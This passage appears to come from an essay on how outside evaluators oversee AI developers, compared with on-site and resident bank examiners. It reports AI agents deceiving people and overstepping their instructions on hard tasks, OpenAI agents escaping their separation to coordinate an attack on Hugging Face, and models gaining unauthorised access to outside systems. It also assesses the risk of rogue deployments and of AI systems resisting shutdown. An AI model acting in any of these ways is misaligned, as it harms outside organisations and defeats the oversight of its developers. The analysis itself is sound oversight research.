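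That could change if progress speeds up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The finding is based on an index of benchmark scores, so it doesn't translate directly into time horizons. But if D fell to two months, quarterly reviews would allow 4-fold growth and yearly reviews about 90-fold.

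There are good reasons not to take the growth figures too literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a doubling doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures for real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly than forecast. If real work is the better measure, infrequent reviews miss less than the table suggests.

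The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of the benchmark. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

The arithmetic also leaves out most of what can go wrong. It assumes that capability grows smoothly, but a real system may stay the same for weeks and then change overnight. Because it covers only capability, it would barely reflect the April update to GPT-4o, where the problem was flattery.

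Keeping an evaluator at a company shortens T, but it doesn't necessarily make results arrive sooner, because someone still has to run the tests, check them and write them up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one to two weeks as the minimum time for one such measurement, which is longer than GPT-4o's sycophantic version lasted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, came out on May 19, about nine weeks after the period ended. The developer can learn of a finding long before the public does. But for anyone waiting for the published report, cutting a month from L reduces the average age of the evidence twice as much as cutting a month from T.

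Too few staff can also cancel out the benefit of a constant presence. Suppose a permanent team needs two weeks to examine one system, and the developer has ten systems that matter. The team gets back to each system only every 20 weeks, which is worse than a quarterly review by a group large enough to examine all ten. Even METR faces this constraint. Its public list of time horizons had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns that limited capacity may lead it to skip releases.

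Frequent testing also helps little when the tests have become too easy. With its current tasks, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Reviews triggered by events

Event-triggered evaluation avoids wasting effort on a system that hasn't changed. If evaluators hear about a change at once, the review starts almost immediately, but it could be delayed indefinitely if the developer never tells them.

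The European code of practice takes this approach in part. It lists new tools and more computing per answer as examples of changes that could require an updated report on a model. But the developer must reassess its safety case only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the case has been "materially undermined", and the developer makes that judgment. American state laws combine fixed reporting dates with triggers that each company defines for itself.

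Kwon and Casper describe how a company could follow such rules and still leave outsiders with badly outdated information. Evaluators assess a system in January. In February, the company fine-tunes it daily, connects new tools and changes how staff use it. By March the system may be substantially different, yet the company has reported nothing because each change was too small to count as material. A sensible remedy would be to compare the current system with the last version evaluators tested, so that small changes add up.

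A company can also misjudge a change without hiding anything. OpenAI expected the April update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the update. Evaluators waiting to hear about an important change would probably have heard nothing until users complained. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

An accident is easier to recognise than a gradual change, but it may already have caused some harm, and evaluators may lack the access they need to investigate it. Charnock and colleagues note that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, the two organisations could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

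Charnock and colleagues favour continuous evaluation, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They would accept periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-up only as a temporary substitute. Standing access could make the triggers more reliable, because evaluators who can read a developer's records of training runs, new tools and changed permissions don't have to wait for the company to decide that a change is worth reporting.

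## METR's reviews of AI companies in 2026

In 2026 METR tried several arrangements between a single test at launch and an ongoing presence. It assessed four companies over the same month, sent people to work inside two companies for days or weeks, and reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. All of this work was temporary, and METR had agreed to most of it before its ongoing access to Anthropic began in the autumn.

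### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies, unlike a pre-release test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents inside these companies (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could start a "rogue deployment". METR uses this term for a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

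Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also used questionnaires to collect non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

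METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

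To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports to it and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity depended most on what the companies disclosed. METR learned, for example, that the architecture of each company's most capable model prevents it from doing long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. People can monitor reasoning only if the model has to write it down. METR could not have confirmed this constraint by testing the models through a customer's interface. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but evaluators cannot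 check such a statement with a questionnaire.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

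The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. METR wrote its private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn.

Under these terms, a company that doesn't appear in the report, such as xAI, might never have been asked, or might have declined or left. A company with alarming results has the most reason to leave, so reports made this way will tend to make the industry look better than it is. The bias was probably small this time, because four of the leading developers stayed to the end. It could be larger in a later round if METR found something worse.

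Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note in the text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

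METR says, with unusual frankness, that it accepted these conditions because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It says this dependence influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller judgment calls, such as how hard to resist redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

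Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers, because a regulator or a prospective employee would want to know which company had the worst problems. A company that came last would have had a strong reason to improve, but also a strong reason to withdraw silently. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

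### Short stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

The three-week stay at Anthropic in March 2026 was a separate project that an Anthropic employee initiated. One METR researcher had access to internal systems and tested some of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in the same way. In both exercises, the testers found weaknesses that were new to the company. After the stay at Anthropic, however, METR judged that models of the time would find it very hard to exploit the weaknesses found there.

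Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one of its findings at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is good evidence that the researcher learned something an outsider with only a model and a system card would have missed. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, since the researcher could have made the finding by examining the systems rather than talking to staff. Being at Anthropic also made it easy to report problems directly to the people who could fix them, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day.

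METR published the results of its OpenAI review on October 22, but they describe the monitoring system as it was three months earlier, on July 21. OpenAI could act on the findings before publication.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, was meant to explain an attack that had already happened. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let them spend two days on its premises and answer seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test they were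 taking had contributed. OpenAI added the last question.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that this material was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6, and again on August 15 and 16. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

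The investigators could then check how complete their evidence was. They tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts were missing small parts of an agent's activity. This check was much better than having to trust the company's selection, and it was possible only because the investigators had a separate record of the messages to compare with the transcripts.

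Working at OpenAI also let them ask follow-up questions. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, including about how the company had assembled the datasets. On their third visit, they learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. Each return visit led them to expand and revise the report considerably.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for automated use of a model. OpenAI provided the credits for free, but METR took no payment for the work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

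GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral analyst either, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no human team could have covered this much material in six days.

A good deal stayed closed. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated the model and locked it away after the incident. The agreement also excluded several important questions:

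- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as July 7 to 13. OpenAI had formally set it at June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from the shorter period. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators could therefore explain the events of that one week in great detail, but could not determine whether they were likely to happen again.

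OpenAI published its own 37-page account on August 26, the same day the investigators published their 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account in advance, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than a hundred. The investigators changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

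Wijk and colleagues admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they worried that a bad experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. The worry is reasonable, since a company that invites outsiders in takes a risk that a more secretive company avoids. But it gives investigators a reason to go easy on the company they are investigating. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions.

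### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models were safe enough. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. In May, METR (2026) found that another report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. Outside review affected what Anthropic wrote, but a company can correct an argument without changing its models or safeguards.

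The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

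In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports this rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

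The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because its developer aligned it well, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each improvement weakens the case for safety. METR published this review on October 20, 97 days after the period it covered, which is about three-quarters of the estimated 129 days it takes time horizons to double.

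The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues had no standing access and based their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", solely on the confidential internal report. This was enough for METR to reject an important part of Anthropic's argument, which suggests that serious criticism does not always require extended access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after feedback.

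On November 5, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. Anthropic shared much more information for this review, including the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, apart from its doubt about the early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on the speed-up from AI. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less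 than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

More data did not settle how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its companion assessment of that question, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gave readers more information about the evidence than the *Frontier Risk Report* did.

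Anthropic also found a security incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had examined anything. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident in August if it had not been preparing material for an outside reviewer.

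### Time, access and terms

In 2026, deeper access gave METR most of what it could not have learned from public documents, without requiring evaluators to stay permanently. The facts about model architecture came from the companies' disclosures, the doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came partly from an unredacted report, and the findings of the three-week tests came from working with live systems. METR says that breadth of analysis and depth of access allowed the *Frontier Risk Report* to put limits on the risk without the caveats METR's earlier projects had needed.

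The effect of time is easiest to see at OpenAI, where the visit tripled in length, but other conditions changed too. The investigators got more than four times as many transcripts for their third visit, and OpenAI raised the speed limit on their AI analysis tenfold. If they had spent six days with the first 285 transcripts, they would still have been missing most of the agents.

The reviewers seem to have needed more time as well as more data. They ran some experiments on the smaller dataset but had to leave before they could repeat them on the full one, so parts of the final report may omit relevant events. They also had to trust their AI analysts more than they wanted to. A few more weeks would have helped with both problems.

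More time or access would not have removed the limits in the agreements. If OpenAI allows seven questions, investigators who stay for a year may still have only seven. METR had high access for its November assessment, but Anthropic still redacted much of the evidence.

A standing presence should be most useful for catching changes between reviews. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, after METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* in May and before its next round, planned for late 2026. But an evaluator working at OpenAI that month might not have noticed the attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and someone with an employee's access can easily miss what the employees miss. To notice it, the evaluator would have had to check the agents' activity independently at the time.

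Repairs are simpler to check. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found a problem and saw it fixed. An evaluator who returned in June could have checked the repair as well as a permanent team could.

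## Resident bank examiners and what they learn

Supervisors inspect most small American banks on site every 12 or 18 months and watch the largest banks all year. Economists have used regulators' detailed, confidential records of this work to study what supervisors know and whether their work changes anything.

### How continuous supervision works

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the work of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that supervises most of the biggest financial companies. In 2014, when the paper's data end, each of the largest companies had its own team, with the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff and an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added about nine more per company. By comparison, one person worked on METR's three-week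 test at Anthropic.

The team's leader deals with the bank's chief executive and board, the financial analysts deal with its chief financial officer, and other members deal with the heads of its main businesses. Many meetings are regular, and some have no fixed agenda. Supervisors ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision, or what analysis they did first. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. Such questioning is a sensible way to get at tacit knowledge, and it's hard to do with a questionnaire that the company answers once, in wording agreed on internally.

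The team can request any report or data the bank produces. It receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and it has access to the bank's internal reporting systems. Reports written for the bank's own managers and directors are particularly useful, because they show what those people knew when they made decisions. The team has too much material to study in detail, so it mainly looks for changes.

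When something looks wrong, the team can hold extra meetings, ask for special data and test individual transactions. It can also open a formal examination, with a letter to the bank, a written scope, a closing meeting and a report. Teams often prefer the informal route because it is quicker. Even a permanent team does much of its work as separate projects with a beginning and an end. In 2014, about 60% of staff time on the largest companies went to routine monitoring and other duties, and the rest went to focused investigations, formal examinations and programmes that compared several companies.

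About once a year the team proposed a rating for the bank, from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating could stop a bank from merging or opening branches. For the largest companies, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve made the final decision.

Supervisors put most of their pressure on banks in private. In the mildest order, a "matter requiring attention", they describe a problem and give the bank a set time to fix it. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to the largest companies it supervised, along with 160 more urgent orders. It took only about 20 formal actions of the kind that the Federal Reserve usually publishes. Banks had resolved about half of the milder orders by the end of that period, after an average of 1.4 years. Supervisors have to keep checking for a long time, and they close an order only when they think the repair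 will last.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve made these orders harder to issue. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) lets examiners raise lesser shortcomings as nonbinding observations. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that problems a bank finds itself will normally count as observations too. Supervisors should also ordinarily rely on the bank's internal auditors to judge whether it has fixed a problem. These rules could reduce examiners' influence without changing their access.

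### Where the examiners work

For about ten years before 2014, the New York teams spent roughly 90% of their hours at the banks. In 2014 the figure was about 55%, and the teams were moving permanently to the New York Fed's offices. Eisenbach and colleagues give three reasons for the move: staff could now reach the banks' internal systems remotely, working together made it easier to share information about different banks, and leaving the banks would help analysts stay independent.

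The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, tends to keep staff at the largest ones, while British supervisors mostly work off-site.

The New York teams kept their assigned banks, reports and meetings when they moved off the banks' premises, so their supervision was still continuous. It would be useful to know whether they learned less after the move, but Eisenbach and colleagues set out to describe supervision and did not try to measure how well it worked.

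### What examiners know that outsiders don't

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tested whether examiners' ratings contain anything beyond the available figures. They used 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 2005 to 2023. First they predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its accounts and, if its shares were publicly traded, stock market data. The predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They then calculated how far the examiner had departed from the prediction:

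deviation = actual rating − predicted rating, rounded to a whole number

If examiners learn things by being close to a bank, their ratings should depart further from the prediction when they have better access. The average deviation, ignoring its direction, was 0.219 grades. Because ratings are whole numbers, examiners must have agreed with the rounded prediction at least 78% of the time. The deviation varied with access as follows:

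| Comparison | Difference in average deviation |
|---|---|
| Off-site rather than on-site examination | 0.027 grades smaller |
| Examiner's office over 50 miles away rather than under 25 | 0.033 grades smaller |
| Both off-site and over 50 miles away | About 0.07 grades smaller |
| Publicly traded rather than privately held company | 0.042 grades smaller |

If most deviations are one grade, a difference of 0.07 means about seven fewer disagreements with the prediction per 100 examinations. That is a third of the average, which isn't trivial, but most banks would get the same rating from a nearby examiner on the premises as from a distant one at a desk. Working on-site mattered mainly at privately held companies, about which the public knows least.

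An examiner's rating may deviate from what the figures predict because of something a manager let slip, or just because the examiner is harsh. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that an examiner who is one grade harsher than predicted at other banks tends to be about a quarter of a grade harsher at the current one. But they also found that deviations predict what banks do next, even after allowing for each examiner's usual strictness. After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets fall by 5.9% and its capital ratio rises by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

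This shows that banks respond to ratings, but they would presumably also respond to a mistaken bad rating. Unexpectedly lenient ratings are followed by slightly more bad loans. If examiners had been lenient because they privately knew a bank was sound, one would expect fewer bad loans. The leniency may have encouraged the bank to take risks, or the examiners may have been wrong.

But the method probably understates what examiners know. The prediction uses the previous rating, which reflects what earlier examiners found, so the deviation captures mostly new information.

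The result for distance is firmer than the result for on-site work. When the researchers looked only at occasions when a bank's examiner changed, distance still mattered but the effect of on-site examination weakened. They suggest that too few banks switched between on-site and off-site examinations to measure that effect well. The study compares ways of doing an examination that usually happens once a year, so it supports visiting in person but doesn't compare visiting examiners with resident ones.

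AI evaluators could copy the basic design by having one team assess a developer from its documents alone and another answer the same questions with full access. Comparing their answers would show what the access had added, which nobody can tell from a single report.

Banks often correct their documents after an inspection, which is more direct evidence that inspections uncover things missing from them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied more than 200,000 examinations of American commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. Banks file accounts every quarter and sometimes revise them later. The chance that a bank would revise its income or equity (its assets minus its debts) rose sharply in the month of an examination. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% revised their equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, and hardly any revised it upwards.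 In failing banks, equity as a share of assets fell by about 9 percentage points over five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only after revisions.

Corrections jumped more when federal examiners led the visit than when state examiners did, even though the two alternated on a schedule the banks knew in advance. So at least some of the corrections must have come from what the examiners did, although some banks may also save corrections for the visit. This is the best evidence in banking that outsiders working on site can find errors in what a company reports about itself, though most of these examiners were visiting rather than resident.

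Correia and colleagues also found that examiners usually recognise a bank that is about to fail. In the year before they failed, 70% of banks had the worst possible rating and only 7% had one of the two best. This is less impressive because supervisors normally decide when to close a failing bank, so they are partly predicting their own decision. Over longer periods, simple financial figures predicted failure better than the ratings did.

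### Whether closer supervision changes what banks do

Supervisors pay more attention to troubled banks, so a simple comparison of banks would make supervision appear to cause trouble. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem with a natural experiment from the 2008 financial crisis. Federal and state agencies take turns leading the examinations of many small banks, and federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating. In the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one.

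Federal agencies sometimes step in early when a bank gets into trouble. To separate this from the effect of strictness, the researchers relied on whose turn it was to examine each bank before the crisis. They compared about 3,600 banks, all with less than $10 billion in assets, from late 2008 to 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of the stricter examiner | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 3 or worse | 9.5 percentage points more likely | 21% |
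| Number of examinations | 0.5 more | 4.6 |
| Total dividends, as a share of pre-crisis assets | 1.4 percentage points lower | 11% |
| Public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points more likely | 18% |
| Bank failed | 3.2 percentage points more likely | 3.4% |
| Time until failure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost of failure to the deposit insurer, as a share of assets | 9 percentage points lower | 22% |

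Strict examiners nearly doubled the bank failure rate, probably by making banks admit losses and closing insolvent ones that a more lenient examiner would have left open. This saved the deposit insurer money, though the estimate of the saving is imprecise because only 116 of the banks failed. However, the banks under stricter supervision lent less during the crisis and cut jobs and branches.

Both groups of banks had visiting examiners, and the experiment varied how strict the examiners were. A single visit from a strict examiner early in the crisis could affect a bank for years, partly because a bad rating led to more visits. This suggests that, for AI companies, how strict evaluators are may matter at least as much as how long they stay, although the bank examiners also had the power to shut a bank down.

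Supervisors also visited banks more often when the danger was greater. Examinations were 415 days apart on average, but 177 days apart in a bank's final year. Adjusting the frequency of visits is cheaper than keeping a permanent team at every bank, provided supervisors notice early enough which banks need extra visits.

Two other studies looked at the distance between banks and their supervisors. The OCC supervises banks through more than 60 field offices, and it has closed some and passed their banks to offices further away. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) traced these changes in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, using three decades of internal telephone directories. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures were not a response to the behaviour of the small office's banks.

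After the OCC closed an office, the affected banks let their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, shrink relative to their assets. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the same three researchers, reports that the ratio fell by 3.7% more than at other banks in the same metropolitan area, which would take a bank from 9% to about 8.7%. The banks did this by paying more to shareholders, and two to three years later more of them failed. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks did the opposite. Closures had no effect on neighbouring state-chartered banks, which the OCC doesn't supervise.

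Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found a similar result in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (2024). They studied how community banks, whose examiners travel to them, responded when any of the three federal regulators closed offices between 2002 and 2013. After a closure, the affected banks increased lending by 6–10%, much of it in riskier kinds of loan, and were more likely to fail in the 2008–09 crisis.

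Banks became riskier when their examiners moved away. If closeness mainly made examiners soft on banks they knew well, those banks should have become safer. The benefits of closeness therefore seem to outweigh the danger of capture, at least on average and for small banks.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Examiners who are farther away might learn less, visit less often, or give less advice. Gopalan and colleagues argue that distance itself matters, on the evidence that the effect grows with the extra driving time. In their 2017 results, however, it grew this way only for some sizes of bank, and not when all banks were analyzed together.

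They also made one of the few checks on whether the length of the relationship matters. Banks with the longest ties to a closed office changed less when they lost it than banks with shorter ties, though they should have changed more if examiners' value came from long acquaintance. The banks' good habits may have become established, or long acquaintance may have already made the examiners less demanding. Either way, the finding doesn't support the idea that supervisors become steadily more effective the longer they know a company.

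Other research has looked at how much attention banks get from examiners. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Rezende and Wu (2014), which used the size thresholds that determine how often a bank must be examined on site and found that banks examined more often performed better. They also cite Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) on a savings bank regulator that moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners quit, and the savings banks it supervised became riskier.

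Together these studies make a fairly strong case for frequent visits by strict examiners who are based nearby. None of them compares a bank with a resident team to a similar bank with only visiting examiners, so the case for permanent presence rests on analogy. Banks with resident teams are also much larger and more complicated than the banks in most of these studies, and may need more continuous attention. The positive results also call for some caution because the Federal Reserve employs all four researchers on the ratings study and two of the three on the study of failing banks. The researchers who studied office closures work at universities.

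### What makes the knowledge usable

Examiners have a legal right to information. The Federal Reserve's *Examination Strategy and Risk-Focused Examinations* (2008), part of its manual for examiners, lets them review all the books and records of a bank they supervise. A bank cannot agree to seven questions and refuse the eighth, as OpenAI could with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Even METR's continuing access at Anthropic depends on the company's agreement.

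Confidentiality makes it easier for banks to be frank. Ratings and most orders are secret, so a bank can hand over embarrassing material without frightening its depositors. AI evaluators promise secrecy too, but they give up more by doing so, because publication is often the strongest pressure available to an evaluator with no power to give orders. A bank examiner who can't publish a finding can still order the bank to fix the problem.

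Banks and supervisors also know that they will keep dealing with each other. A bank that misleads its supervisors can expect more intrusive examinations later, while supervisors who make unreasonable demands lose the willing cooperation they need from the bank's staff. Some AI evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also deal with the same developers repeatedly. But a developer, unlike a bank, can end the relationship, so the prospect of future dealings puts more pressure on the evaluator than on the developer.

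Bank supervisors can also compare one company with another. In New York, specialists from different teams met weekly, which helped them tell unusual practices from normal ones. METR gained some of this knowledge by examining four AI companies over the same month. An evaluator who worked permanently inside one developer would have much less of it, unless evaluators at different developers were allowed to share what they learned.

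## Capture and failure to act in banking and auditing

Supervisors can know about a problem for years without making a bank fix it. Capture is one possible reason, but vague rules and slow procedures can have the same effect even when everyone involved is honest and independent. Fixing those rules and procedures requires different remedies from those for capture.

### Two kinds of capture

Some capture works through material rewards. *Bank Supervision* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes several, including future jobs, cheap loans and shares in the bank. A whole agency can also have a financial motive, because some American regulators depend on fees from the banks they examine, and a bank can change regulators by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and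 colleagues, 2013) mentions that JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national charter to a state one and back.

Capture can also come from a shared outlook. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where examiners and bankers share so many values that supervision becomes less objective. Examiners may also come to value their relationships with a bank's staff and avoid decisions that would damage those relationships. Bankers can encourage this, deliberately or not, by making confrontation unpleasant and cooperation rewarding.

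GAO's formal definition of capture covers only cases that the industry causes through its own actions. It would exclude an examiner who adopts a bank's point of view just by working there for years, even though the public would be just as poorly protected. This definition is too narrow for AI evaluators, some of whom already have friends at the companies they evaluate.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

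After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervision of other banks had failed. Beim had unlimited access, eight senior staff to help him and a promise that the results would stay secret. He finished his 27-page report in 2009, and the investigative news organisation ProPublica later described it. Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings by putting them through too many layers of vetting. Some staff acted as gatekeepers for a bank, shielding it from their own colleagues.

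One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused. If capture happens that fast, moving examiners to a new bank every few years can't prevent it. This was only one person's impression, but Beim's main finding supports the same conclusion. Much of the deference came from the New York Fed's own culture, which examiners still work in when they change banks.

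Beim said officials had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but none of the meetings ended with a decision to act. Lack of information therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her less than seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014.

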